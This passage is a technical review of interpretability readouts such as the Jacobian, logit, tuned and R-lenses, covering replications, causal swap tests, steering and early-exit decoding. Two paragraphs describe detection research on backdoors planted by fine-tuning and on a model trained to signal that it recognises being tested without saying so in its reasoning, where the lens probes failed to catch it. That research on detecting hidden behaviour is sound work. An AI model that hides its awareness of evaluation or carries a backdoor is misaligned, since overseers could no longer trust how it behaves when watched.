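The Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens by adding a matrix and by including effects on later positions. Nanda argues that these later effects explain most of its advantage. For example, given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as it processes his name. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it could well come later. A lens that measures effects on later words should therefore detect it more easily than one that measures only effects on the next word.

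Gurnee and colleagues tested versions of the lens that count only effects at the same position, only effects at later positions, or effects with the attention pattern held fixed. They describe the results as fairly consistent, but Nanda notes that the single-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens. According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues still found single-position versions clearer in the late-middle layers. Their score could miss this advantage because the logit lens works well in later layers, and a concept still present there counts as found.

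Yan and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen3-8B with the same six kinds of task. They varied which pairs of positions went into the average and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten.

| Position pairs in the average | Average count |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% of pairs | 22.1 |
| Strongest 1% of pairs | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
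| Different positions only | 15.0 |

Using only same-position effects lowered the count by 9%, and leaving them out lowered it by 20%. On this model, later positions seem to matter less than Nanda's account suggests. But Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens, so their results do not show how much of the Jacobian lens's gain over it comes from same-position or later-position effects. Their count also rises when a lens shows the same concept in many places, whereas the test on Sonnet 4.5 required the concept to appear only once.

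Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count by 18%, which supports the view that weak pairs mostly add noise. The count rose most on prompts in other languages, followed by misspelled words and arithmetic, and hardly changed on multi-step questions.

### Replications and tests on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 sequences of 128 tokens. They wrote their own prompts for the six kinds of task, adapted to what the model could do. Prompts in other languages and misspelled words gave the expected results. Scores for unnamed concepts looked poor, but Nanda counts that task as a success because each prompt allowed only one correct word and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. Multi-step questions gave weak results, and poetry and arithmetic failed.

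Nanda suggests that experimental error or the weaker model could explain the failures. But only two of the six sets clearly reproduced the original results, so the lens's advantage on Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for other models. Nanda still considers it better than the logit lens and useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, but expects many false positives and would not rely on it to confirm an explanation. The method is also fairly practical for large models. Fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, using four sequences.

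Other comparisons with the logit lens show smaller or less consistent gains. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives one clear example from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. On the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first at layers 22–24, and then showed "legs" and "claws".

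*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both lenses to Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, to look for answers that the model represents but does not give. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found such answers for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. In each of the other depth ranges, the Jacobian lens found them for two or three more prompts than the logit lens. The difference consistently favors the Jacobian lens, but its size is uncertain because there were so few prompts.

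*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used the lenses to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that fine-tuning has planted in a model. The researchers compared the weights of Qwen3.5-4B before and after fine-tuning and turned the main differences into ranked lists of words. With the Jacobian lens, words that described the backdoor had a better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But the lens rarely helped when the researchers combined the layers into one list, because it also ranked the same irrelevant words highly at many layers. Nanda predicted this sort of false positive, and it means that finding the same word at several layers is not independent confirmation. Results were mixed when the researchers compared hidden states instead of weights.

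*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, reports the most negative result. On GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 Medium, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, by a single rank. This contradicts Gurnee and colleagues less than the post's title suggests, since they also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the next token, and the logit lens works best on the GPT-2 family.

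The same post reports that the lens was also worse at predicting tokens two to five places ahead, which is more surprising given its purpose. That test compared log-probabilities, though, so an overconfident lens could score worse even if it ranked the words well. Neither test looked for intermediate concepts. Leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the lens improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, so the extreme hidden states at the start of a text can badly distort the average.

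Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested the lens as a detector in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier hidden states with 22 scores based on the lens, each measuring the probability the lens gave to words about evaluation or deployment. None of the scores predicted the symbol reliably, and neither did the linear classifiers and other methods they tried. The lens may have been at some disadvantage because they fitted it to the original model and applied it to the retrained one.

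*U-Space* (2026) reports a better result for detecting wrong answers. Its score combines the average entropy of the model's output with how closely a hidden state matches Jacobian-lens directions for kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity or conflicting evidence. Among answers of similar length, the score separated right from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 on three open reasoning models, 0.02 to 0.05 above the best alternative on each. The directions alone did worse than entropy on one model, so the lens seems to add information to output entropy but cannot replace it.

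### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly uninterpretable words. Early hidden states might not contain concepts in a form that can be put into words, or the lens might fail to read them. Yan and colleagues' analysis suggests the second explanation. On Qwen3-8B, the errors from replacing the remaining layers with one average matrix grew with the number of layers replaced.

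Blank, Bhatia and Nanda tested this directly in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026). They suspected that errors build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers, so they simplified the backward pass. Their R-lens treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant that does not change with the state. It makes similar simplifications in the feedforward networks and is otherwise the same as the J-lens.

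The R-lens often found concepts at much earlier layers than the Jacobian lens. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it showed "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. At the name "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. The advantage generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested.

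These results show that at least some of the early noise comes from the Jacobian lens. They also give reason to doubt the lens as a way to find the layer where a step in a computation happens, because it may first show a concept well after the concept appeared. An early reading from the R-lens is not conclusive either, since "Japan" at layer 2 could be a general association with sushi that the model is not yet using to answer the question.

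A further refinement, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts hidden states into eight groups and averages the Jacobians separately in each, using a simplified backward pass like the R-lens's. It then combines the eight matrices with weights chosen to reveal known intermediate concepts. In the backdoor study, it improved the ranking from weight differences in all 12 settings. Unlike the original, it needs example tasks with known intermediate steps, so tests on similar tasks would tend to overstate its performance.

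### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that have a token of their own. When Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail, the lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the share of concepts the lens found fell sharply as their length increased from one token to four. The concepts it can reveal therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues found that Qwen's lens sometimes showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. A model without a single token for that phrase might represent the same idea in a way the lens couldn't show.

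Gurnee and colleagues' extension, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collect passages that lead up to it and average the hidden states just before it would appear. They adjust that average to isolate what distinguishes the word from others. The template lens found long and short words about equally well, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the final answer too early. These early answers fit the account of regression above, since the template lens also learns which states tend to come before a word.

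Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use the fragments that the lens returns to recover whole phrases. For a question whose unstated step is "black hole", the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their Concept Lens prompts the model to complete such fragments, then scores each completed phrase by how closely its internal representation matches the original hidden state. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. The template lens did so 21.7% of the time.

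The main difficulty was proposing the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts. The model also receives the original prompt when it proposes phrases, so it could infer the missing concept from the prompt rather than from the hidden state. The separate scoring step reduces this risk, because a phrase that fits the prompt must still match the hidden state to rank highly.

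## Causal tests of readouts

A readout can match the final output by using information that the model does not use. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state, a and b, are always equal in ordinary text, and the later layers compute the score for "rain" as 4a. A readout that computes 4b makes the same predictions, and so does one that computes 2a + 2b. No test on ordinary text can distinguish these three calculations. But if a researcher sets b to zero and leaves a unchanged, the prediction of the 4b readout changes and the model's does not.

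*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a more realistic case, in which a lens relies on directions that predict what attention will add at later layers. Such a lens might predict a person's name before the model has copied it from earlier in the text. Erasing the direction the lens relies on would then remove the name from the lens's prediction, but the model could still copy the name later.

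Belrose and colleagues test whether directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model, and whether changing those directions shifts both outputs in the same way.

### Causal basis extraction

The first test needs a list of the directions that the lens relies on most. Causal basis extraction finds them one at a time:

1. Take a direction v, a vector of length one, and erase it from the hidden states by replacing each state's component along v with the average over the dataset.
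2. Measure v's influence on the lens, which is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure.
3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence.
4. Search again among directions at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
5. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states at that layer, run the remaining layers, and measure the KL divergence in the final output.

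The erasure in the first step is:

erased h = h + (average of h·v − h·v) v

Replacing the component with zero would be simpler but could be misleading. If the component is always between 9.9 and 10.1, it carries almost no information about the text, yet the lens and the model may both depend on a value near 10. Setting it to zero would change the output substantially, while setting it to the average changes the component by at most about 0.1.

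Belrose and colleagues ran the search on 131,072 tokens. It doesn't always find the directions in order of influence, so they sorted the directions at the end. The method takes a lot of compute because it optimises as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, one after another, at every layer.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

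The tuned lens's correlation of 0.89 is good evidence that it depends mostly on directions the model also uses. Some correlation is expected, however, because the residual stream carries a direction forward unless a later layer cancels it, and because the lens and the model share their last step. The published correlations cover only the tuned lens, so it is unclear how much lower the logit lens would score.

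The test can also miss an irrelevant feature that always accompanies one the model uses. For the lens that computes 2a + 2b, the most influential direction contains a and b equally. Erasing it replaces each number with its own average, so the lens and the model change by the same amount. The lens passes the test, although half of its score comes from a number that the model ignores.

### Stimulus-response alignment

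Stimulus-response alignment measures whether an intervention moves the lens's output and the model's output in the same direction. The stimulus is the change in the lens's output, and the response is the change in the model's. The two outputs can change by equal amounts in different ways. For example, erasing a direction might make the lens favour "dog" and the model favour "cat", even if the KL divergence is the same for both.

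The score is a cosine similarity between the two changes in log-probability. Each token counts in proportion to its probability in the original final output, so that thousands of rare tokens don't dominate. The calculation first subtracts the weighted average change, because a shift shared by all tokens does not affect the probabilities. Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| | dog | cat | fish |
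|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in lens's logits | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Change in model's logits | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lens, average subtracted | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Model, average subtracted | 0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |

The alignment is 0.64, on a scale where identical changes score 1 and opposite changes score −1. "Dog" gains in both the lens and the model, but the word that loses most differs between them. Doubling the lens's changes would leave the score at 0.64, so alignment does not show whether those changes are too large.

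Belrose and colleagues intervened at one position at a time, replacing the hidden state's components along each lens's ten most influential directions with values from another randomly chosen text. On Pythia 160M, average alignment rose with depth for both lenses and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens at every layer.

The rise with depth is unsurprising, since fewer layers remain in which the model's response can diverge from the lens's. The comparison between lenses is more informative, but each lens was tested on its own ten directions, so part of the difference could come from the interventions rather than from how closely each lens's response matches the model's.

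*Optimal ablation for interpretability* measures similar properties on GPT-2 XL and compares the tuned lens with the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens, which keeps more of the model. The OCA lens runs the feedforward parts of all later layers but replaces each later attention output at the last position with a trained constant. It was significantly more faithful than the tuned lens on both measures, at all layers. This is expected, since the OCA lens reuses much of the model's own computation, but it shows that the tuned lens is less faithful than a readout can be without new information from other positions.

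The OCA lens also predicted the output better than the tuned lens did. Its loss fell below 0.01 by about layer 35 of 48, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. If "the last layer" means the last hidden state, a translator could have reached zero loss there by leaving the state unchanged, so the tuned lens in this comparison may have been poorly trained.

### Jacobian lens ablations and swaps

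*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from a known concept instead of the lens's most influential directions. For the Mars question described earlier, the researchers take each lens's direction for the token "Mars", remove it from the hidden state, and measure the change in the final output.

For a direction d of length one, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applies the same kinds of edit to models that reuse their layers, writes the removal as:

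h ← h − (h · d) d

On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. The edit sets the component to zero, not to its average, so a direction with a large constant component could look more important than it is. Gurnee and colleagues also measured whether answers changed in the expected way, which general damage to the model is less likely to cause.

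One causal test swaps one concept for another in a model's intermediate state. If the state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap gives it 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves everything outside the directions for those two concepts unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step questions, swaps along Jacobian-lens directions produced the answer for the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

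A swap could also work if the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model was still using "spider" to work out the number.

The swaps were less reliable when the model used one concept to answer different kinds of questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated where the lens had found little of the original concept, so the model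 may have represented it along another direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also represented intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each average into a sparse combination of Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The sparse combination carried about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from reintroducing the concept along the lens's directions, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. The lens therefore seems to identify a small part of the hidden state that has much of the effect on these answers.

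A concept can appear in the Jacobian lens without affecting the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens correctly showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, give an example of a famous author, or continue the text. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the language the model named and changed its author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it did not rely on that direction for this task.

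The model could break lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers, and swapping number directions did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed its answer.

Larger ablations also affected some tasks much more than others. The researchers removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification was almost unchanged. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

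These results come from Anthropic's own models, and there is little outside evidence. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* also tested interventions on Minerva-7B, using 25 prompts, 18 of them from one category. It concludes that the Jacobian lens is mainly useful for reading hidden states rather than changing them.

A lens can have a causal effect without being built from derivatives. The template lens, built by averaging the hidden states before each word, was about as good as the Jacobian lens at swapping single-token concepts, slightly better on one set of questions and slightly worse on another. Using templates to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of the names did not. The tuned lens's poor results may therefore come more from its focus on the next token than from its use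 of correlations.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

The tuned lens did well in 2023 and poorly in 2026 because the tests measured different things. The 2023 test, causal basis extraction, checks whether the directions that drive the lens's next-token prediction also drive the model's. The 2026 tests check whether the lens's direction for a particular word is the one the model uses to represent that word as an intermediate step.

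Suppose one number in the hidden state, m, represents Mars, and the later layers use it to answer "red". A tuned lens learns to turn m into a high score for "red". Erasing m removes "red" from both the lens's prediction and the model's answer, so the lens passes the 2023 test. But training does little to connect m with the word "Mars", which rarely comes next in such texts, so the lens's direction for "Mars" may contain almost none of m. Removing that direction would then leave the model's answer unchanged, and the lens would fail the 2026 test.

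The same example shows how the tuned lens could pass the causal test in 2023 and still skip ahead to a later stage of the computation than the model has reached. Passing the test shows only that the lens and the model depend on the same information.

The studies also used different models, texts and erasure methods, which could explain some of the gap. Running causal basis extraction and concept swaps on all three lenses in one open model would show how much of the gap remains.

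### Choosing a layer for steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. If a lens shows where a concept affects the output, it might also show where to steer. Billa tested this on the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B with five families of prompts. For each family, Billa chose one target answer, such as "Spanish" for geography, and computed a vector at every layer:

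steering vector = average state on prompts with the target answer − average state on the other prompts

Billa added this vector to the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose. The layer selected for each lens was the one where its readings were most often correct. The table compares these layers with the best layer from a full search. The percentages give the steering effect as a share of the best possible effect.

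| Family | Best layer | Logit lens | Effect | Tuned lens | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The logit lens identified the best or nearly best layer for four of the five families, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. The tuned lens was never off by more than three layers, but an error of two or three layers could remove most of the effect.

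Billa explains that a steering vector added late in the model reaches the output mostly through the final normalisation and unembedding matrix. The logit lens uses the same path. The tuned lens first applies a correction that the model doesn't apply to the steering vector, so it can decode an answer at a layer where adding the vector has little effect.

The evidence for the ranking is modest. The vector for analogies came from only three prompts with the target answer, the one for word changes from four, and the one for sequences from ten. Logit-lens accuracy and steering effect also both rise with depth. Controlling for depth lowered their correlation across the five families to 0.51, which is still clearly above zero.

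A trained linear classifier showed the difference between the presence of information and its use most clearly. It distinguished target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering the early layers by adding the corresponding vector did not change the answer.

### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result, in which steering succeeds in early layers where the logit lens detects nothing. The study uses function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the average hidden state on prompts with 15 worked examples minus the average on prompts without examples.

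The study covers 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A task counts as steerable if the vector gives more than 10% accuracy, and as decodable if the logit lens, at its best layer, ranks the right token in the top ten more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 task-model pairs, 58 were both, 10 were steerable only, 3 were decodable only and 1 was neither. For capitals on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%. The paper also gives an average steering accuracy of 66.5% over eight prompt wordings, so 88% probably reflects the best conditions.

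The two figures come from different runs. Nadaf takes the main lens readings without the steering vector. The 5.6% comes from the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. So the unsteered model was rarely about to give the capital as its next token, and when it was not, a lens reading without the capital was not missing the model's answer.

The scoring also differs, because steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in a short generated text, usually up to five tokens, while the lens has to show the answer's first token at the first position. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering and found a lens accuracy of at most 7.8% for capitals on the same model. If that includes the last layer, most of the correct answers must have come after the first generated token or begun with a token that the scoring didn't count. A lens reading at the first position would then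 be a poor test of whether the answer was readable.

Nadaf reports that 13 of 14 such gaps remained with a tuned lens (the paper's main analysis counts 10 gaps). But Nadaf's learned map is much more restricted than the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues. It can rescale and shift each dimension of the hidden state but cannot mix dimensions, so it would fail on the earlier "trumpet" example, which a full translator can solve.

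For Llama 3.1 8B, the restricted map has about 8,000 parameters per layer, compared with 16.8 million for a full translator. It was also trained by least squares on about 8,000 examples to reproduce the last hidden state, not the output distribution. Layers with larger corrections tended to become less readable, which could happen if the map was fitting dimensions that hardly affect the prediction. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a full tuned lens would find.

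A small neural network trained on the hidden states recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. To rule out guessing from common answers, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers and required the first to do clearly better. When the task was to name a word's first letter, the first network ranked the right answer in its top ten 91% of the time on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, compared with 35% for the shuffled control and 8% for the logit lens. Nadaf concludes that the information in these five cases is nonlinearly encoded. But without a test of a full linear map, the results do not rule out the possibility that it lies in directions the restricted map cannot reach.

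The results of the two steering studies can be reconciled because their vectors represent different things. Billa's vectors separate one answer from others, so they work best near the output, where the unembedding matrix can decode them. A function vector separates a prompt with worked examples from one without. Later layers can use it to compute different answers for different inputs, and it need not resemble any of those answers. In some cases, the answer becomes readable after those layers have run. For example, steering the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to name an object's colour raised the logit lens's top-ten accuracy from 1% to 92%.

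## Early exit and error detection

A readout can be useful in practice even if it reveals little about how a model works. If an early layer already gives the final answer, the remaining layers are unnecessary. If the early and final answers differ, the difference may indicate an error.

### The exit rule

Early exit applies a readout while the model generates text and stops at the first layer l where

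c(l) ≥ λ

Here c(l) is the readout's confidence and λ is a threshold. If the confidence does not reach λ at any layer, the model runs all its layers.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, compared three confidence measures on a version of Google's T5 with an eight-layer decoder. Using the gap between the two highest token probabilities let the model skip the most layers. A small classifier trained to predict whether a layer's top token would match the final one also worked well. Using the cosine similarity between neighbouring hidden states often did worse than giving every token the same number of layers.

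When a token exits early, it has no hidden states in the layers above, but later tokens that run those layers need them for attention. Schuster and colleagues fill the gap by copying the exit state upwards. To test this, they let each token exit at the first layer whose top prediction matched the final layer's, which a real system could not know without running every layer. Copying did almost no harm in this model. Tokens used only 1.53 layers on average, and the news summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

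### Calibrating the threshold

The method of Schuster and colleagues, called CALM, chooses the threshold to limit the loss of quality over whole texts. The user sets a tolerance δ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user also sets ε, the acceptable risk of choosing a threshold that exceeds this tolerance. CALM then works down from a high threshold:

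1. Generate text with and without early exit on n calibration prompts, and measure the average difference.
2. Calculate a bound on the chance of measuring an average this low if the true average were above δ.
3. If the bound is at most ε, accept the threshold and try the next lower one.
4. At the first failure, stop and use the last accepted threshold, or the full model if there is none.

The simplest bound, for a measured average below δ, is:

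p = exp(−2n · (δ − measured average)²)

With 500 prompts, a tolerance of 0.10 and a measured average of 0.04, p is 0.027, which passes at ε = 0.05. A measured average of 0.05 fails, with p = 0.082, even though that average is only half the tolerance. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound in practice. Stopping at the first failure prevents the method from trying many thresholds until one passes by luck.

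CALM's guarantee covers the average over new prompts, not each answer, and it assumes that those prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. It holds even if the readout is poorly calibrated, but if the readout is overconfident, CALM sets a higher threshold and saves less time.

The table shows results for the probability-gap measure at ε = 0.05. The speedups are estimates for the whole model.

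| Task | Layers used, δ = 0.10 | Speedup | Layers used, δ = 0.25 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73 | 1.41× | 2.62 | 2.57× |
| English–French translation | 3.35 | 2.01× | 1.76 | 2.83× |
| Answering questions about a passage | 1.65 | 1.63× | 1.03 | 1.88× |

Each confidence check computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. For summaries at the stricter tolerance, these checks raised the total arithmetic to more than twice that of the full model. The speedup depends on running each check in parallel with the next layer, so it could disappear on hardware without spare capacity.

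*Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) proposes updating the early-exit confidence threshold during generation. The method records the shallow layer's confidence and whether its token matched the deep layer's, then picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated probability of a match is high enough. This controls agreement on single tokens, a weaker aim than controlling the quality of a whole text.

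### Trained and frozen models

Schuster and colleagues trained their model to predict the next token from every decoder layer and weighted each layer's loss by the layer's number, so the first of the eight layers gets about 3% of the weight and the last gets 22%. *BitSkip* (2025), which builds on LayerSkip, gives earlier layers more weight. In its 12-layer model, the first layer gets 32% and the last gets less than 3%. It also skips layers at random during training, skipping deeper layers more often but never the last.

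Early-exit training rewards early layers for storing predictions in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Ordinary training does not directly reward this, so good early readings from a model trained for early exit are weak evidence about other models. If a model is frozen, only a better readout can improve its early readings.

Early exit with direct unembedding saves little computation on most frozen models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models exit once a layer's logits were similar enough to the final ones, which a real system would not yet have computed. They measured the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. On MMLU, this was 4.7% for Llama 2 7B, 0.18% for Llama 3 8B and 0.10% for Qwen3 8B. They conclude that newer models are less suited to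 early exit, although the best result, 7.3%, came from GPT-OSS 20B, which is newer than Llama 3.

These figures are not a true upper limit. Wei and colleagues compared logits by cosine similarity, which is an unreliable guide to whether the top tokens match. They also tested no learned readouts, which can make a very large difference. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) read the middle layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B and counted a token as acceptable if it was among the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the final output's probability. Direct unembedding gave an acceptable token at no more than 1.4% of positions, while an affine map like the tuned lens gave one at 61–78%. The low savings that Wei and colleagues found may therefore be mostly due to the logit lens.

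### Speed and accuracy with learned readouts

Kaplan used affine readouts for early exit on frozen Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. A token exited at the middle layer if its probability there exceeded a threshold, chosen so that 90% of early tokens were acceptable. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, this threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.89 for English explanations and 0.98 for the same explanations in Chinese. If the readout were well calibrated, at least 90% of tokens with a confidence above 0.90 would match the model's choice, so the higher threshold for Chinese means the readout was overconfident there.

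On Qwen2.5 7B, a threshold of 0.85 gave estimated speedups of 1.13–1.38×, and timings on a laptop came close to these estimates. But acceptable tokens did not ensure correct answers. The next table shows how many of 60 arithmetic problems each model solved.

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 34 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 40 | 28 |

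At the lower threshold, Qwen2.5 7B got four-fifths of the problems wrong, yet 87% of its early tokens were acceptable, the highest share for any of the seven kinds of text. Kaplan explains that a response has about 200 tokens and perhaps five of them contain the answer, so errors in those few hardly change the average. CALM could avoid this failure if it measured quality by whether the answer is correct, because thresholds like these would then fail its test.

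Errors also accumulate, because each token from an early exit becomes part of the model's later input. When Kaplan made every token exit at layer 12 of a 24-layer model, the text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens. A later exit can be much safer. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) replaces the last five of 26 layers with an affine map for every token. The task score was 0.618, against 0.619 for the full model, and generation was 1.22 times as fast. No token uses the last five layers, so there are no missing states to fill in.

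*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similarly modest gains on LLaMA 7B and Vicuna 7B, for questions with single-token answers. The speedup was 1.15× at the most accurate settings and 1.40× when accuracy was allowed to fall by up to one percentage point.

*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) reports larger speedups of 1.53–2.16×, but its "exited" tokens still pass through copies of all the remaining layers. The copies run faster because they store each weight in 4 bits, and they supply the states that later tokens need. In Llama 3.1 8B, tokens left the full-precision model after an average of about three of its 32 layers, so most of the speedup comes from compression.

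On school mathematics problems, this model's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4% with River-LLM and to 69.8% when every layer was compressed. With a better compression method, accuracy was 77.3% with River-LLM and 76.2% with every layer compressed. Choosing when to exit therefore added only about one percentage point with the better method, and compressing every layer was slightly faster.

Another approach, self-speculative decoding, uses early exits only for drafting. Part of the model generates several draft tokens, and the full model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. A bad early prediction therefore slows generation but does not affect the quality of the text. *SpecBound* uses this approach to preserve the full model's output exactly. *ConfLayers* (2026) uses intermediate confidence to choose which layers to skip while drafting, and reports speedups of up to 1.4×.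 For tasks like arithmetic, where a few tokens determine the answer, using early readouts for drafts seems much safer than using them as final output.

### When an earlier layer is right

All of these methods treat the final output as the standard. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied cases where the final output is worse than an earlier reading. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, all mislabelled in a consistent way, such as "sport" for every vegetable. They then gave the models a new question and applied the logit lens at each layer.

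Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and incorrect examples. It then diverged sharply, and in GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. In the layers after the split, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets for the full models and for versions with the late layers' updates set to zero.

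| Model | False labels, full | False labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly large. An earlier layer of Llama 2 7B also beat the last layer on all 14 datasets.

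These scores use the median-adjusted accuracy described earlier, which requires a set of similar questions. Someone with a single question could not apply the adjustment and might gain less from reading an earlier layer.

Further experiments identified a cause without using the lens to read intermediate states. Removing only the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy with false labels to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late feedforward parts gave 38.0%. Some of these heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples.

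Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model has the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. A less striking explanation is that the early layers have not yet used the examples' labels, so false labels cannot affect their predictions. The final output is also wrong only when judged against the true labels, since repeating a consistent pattern of false labels is a reasonable prediction of how the text will continue.

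The logit lens works too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo for this test, so Belrose and colleagues repeated it with the tuned lens on one BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy with false labels peaked at about 0.40–0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output on ordinary text, yet its early readouts here were more accurate than the final output, so the effect is unlikely to come from direct unembedding alone.

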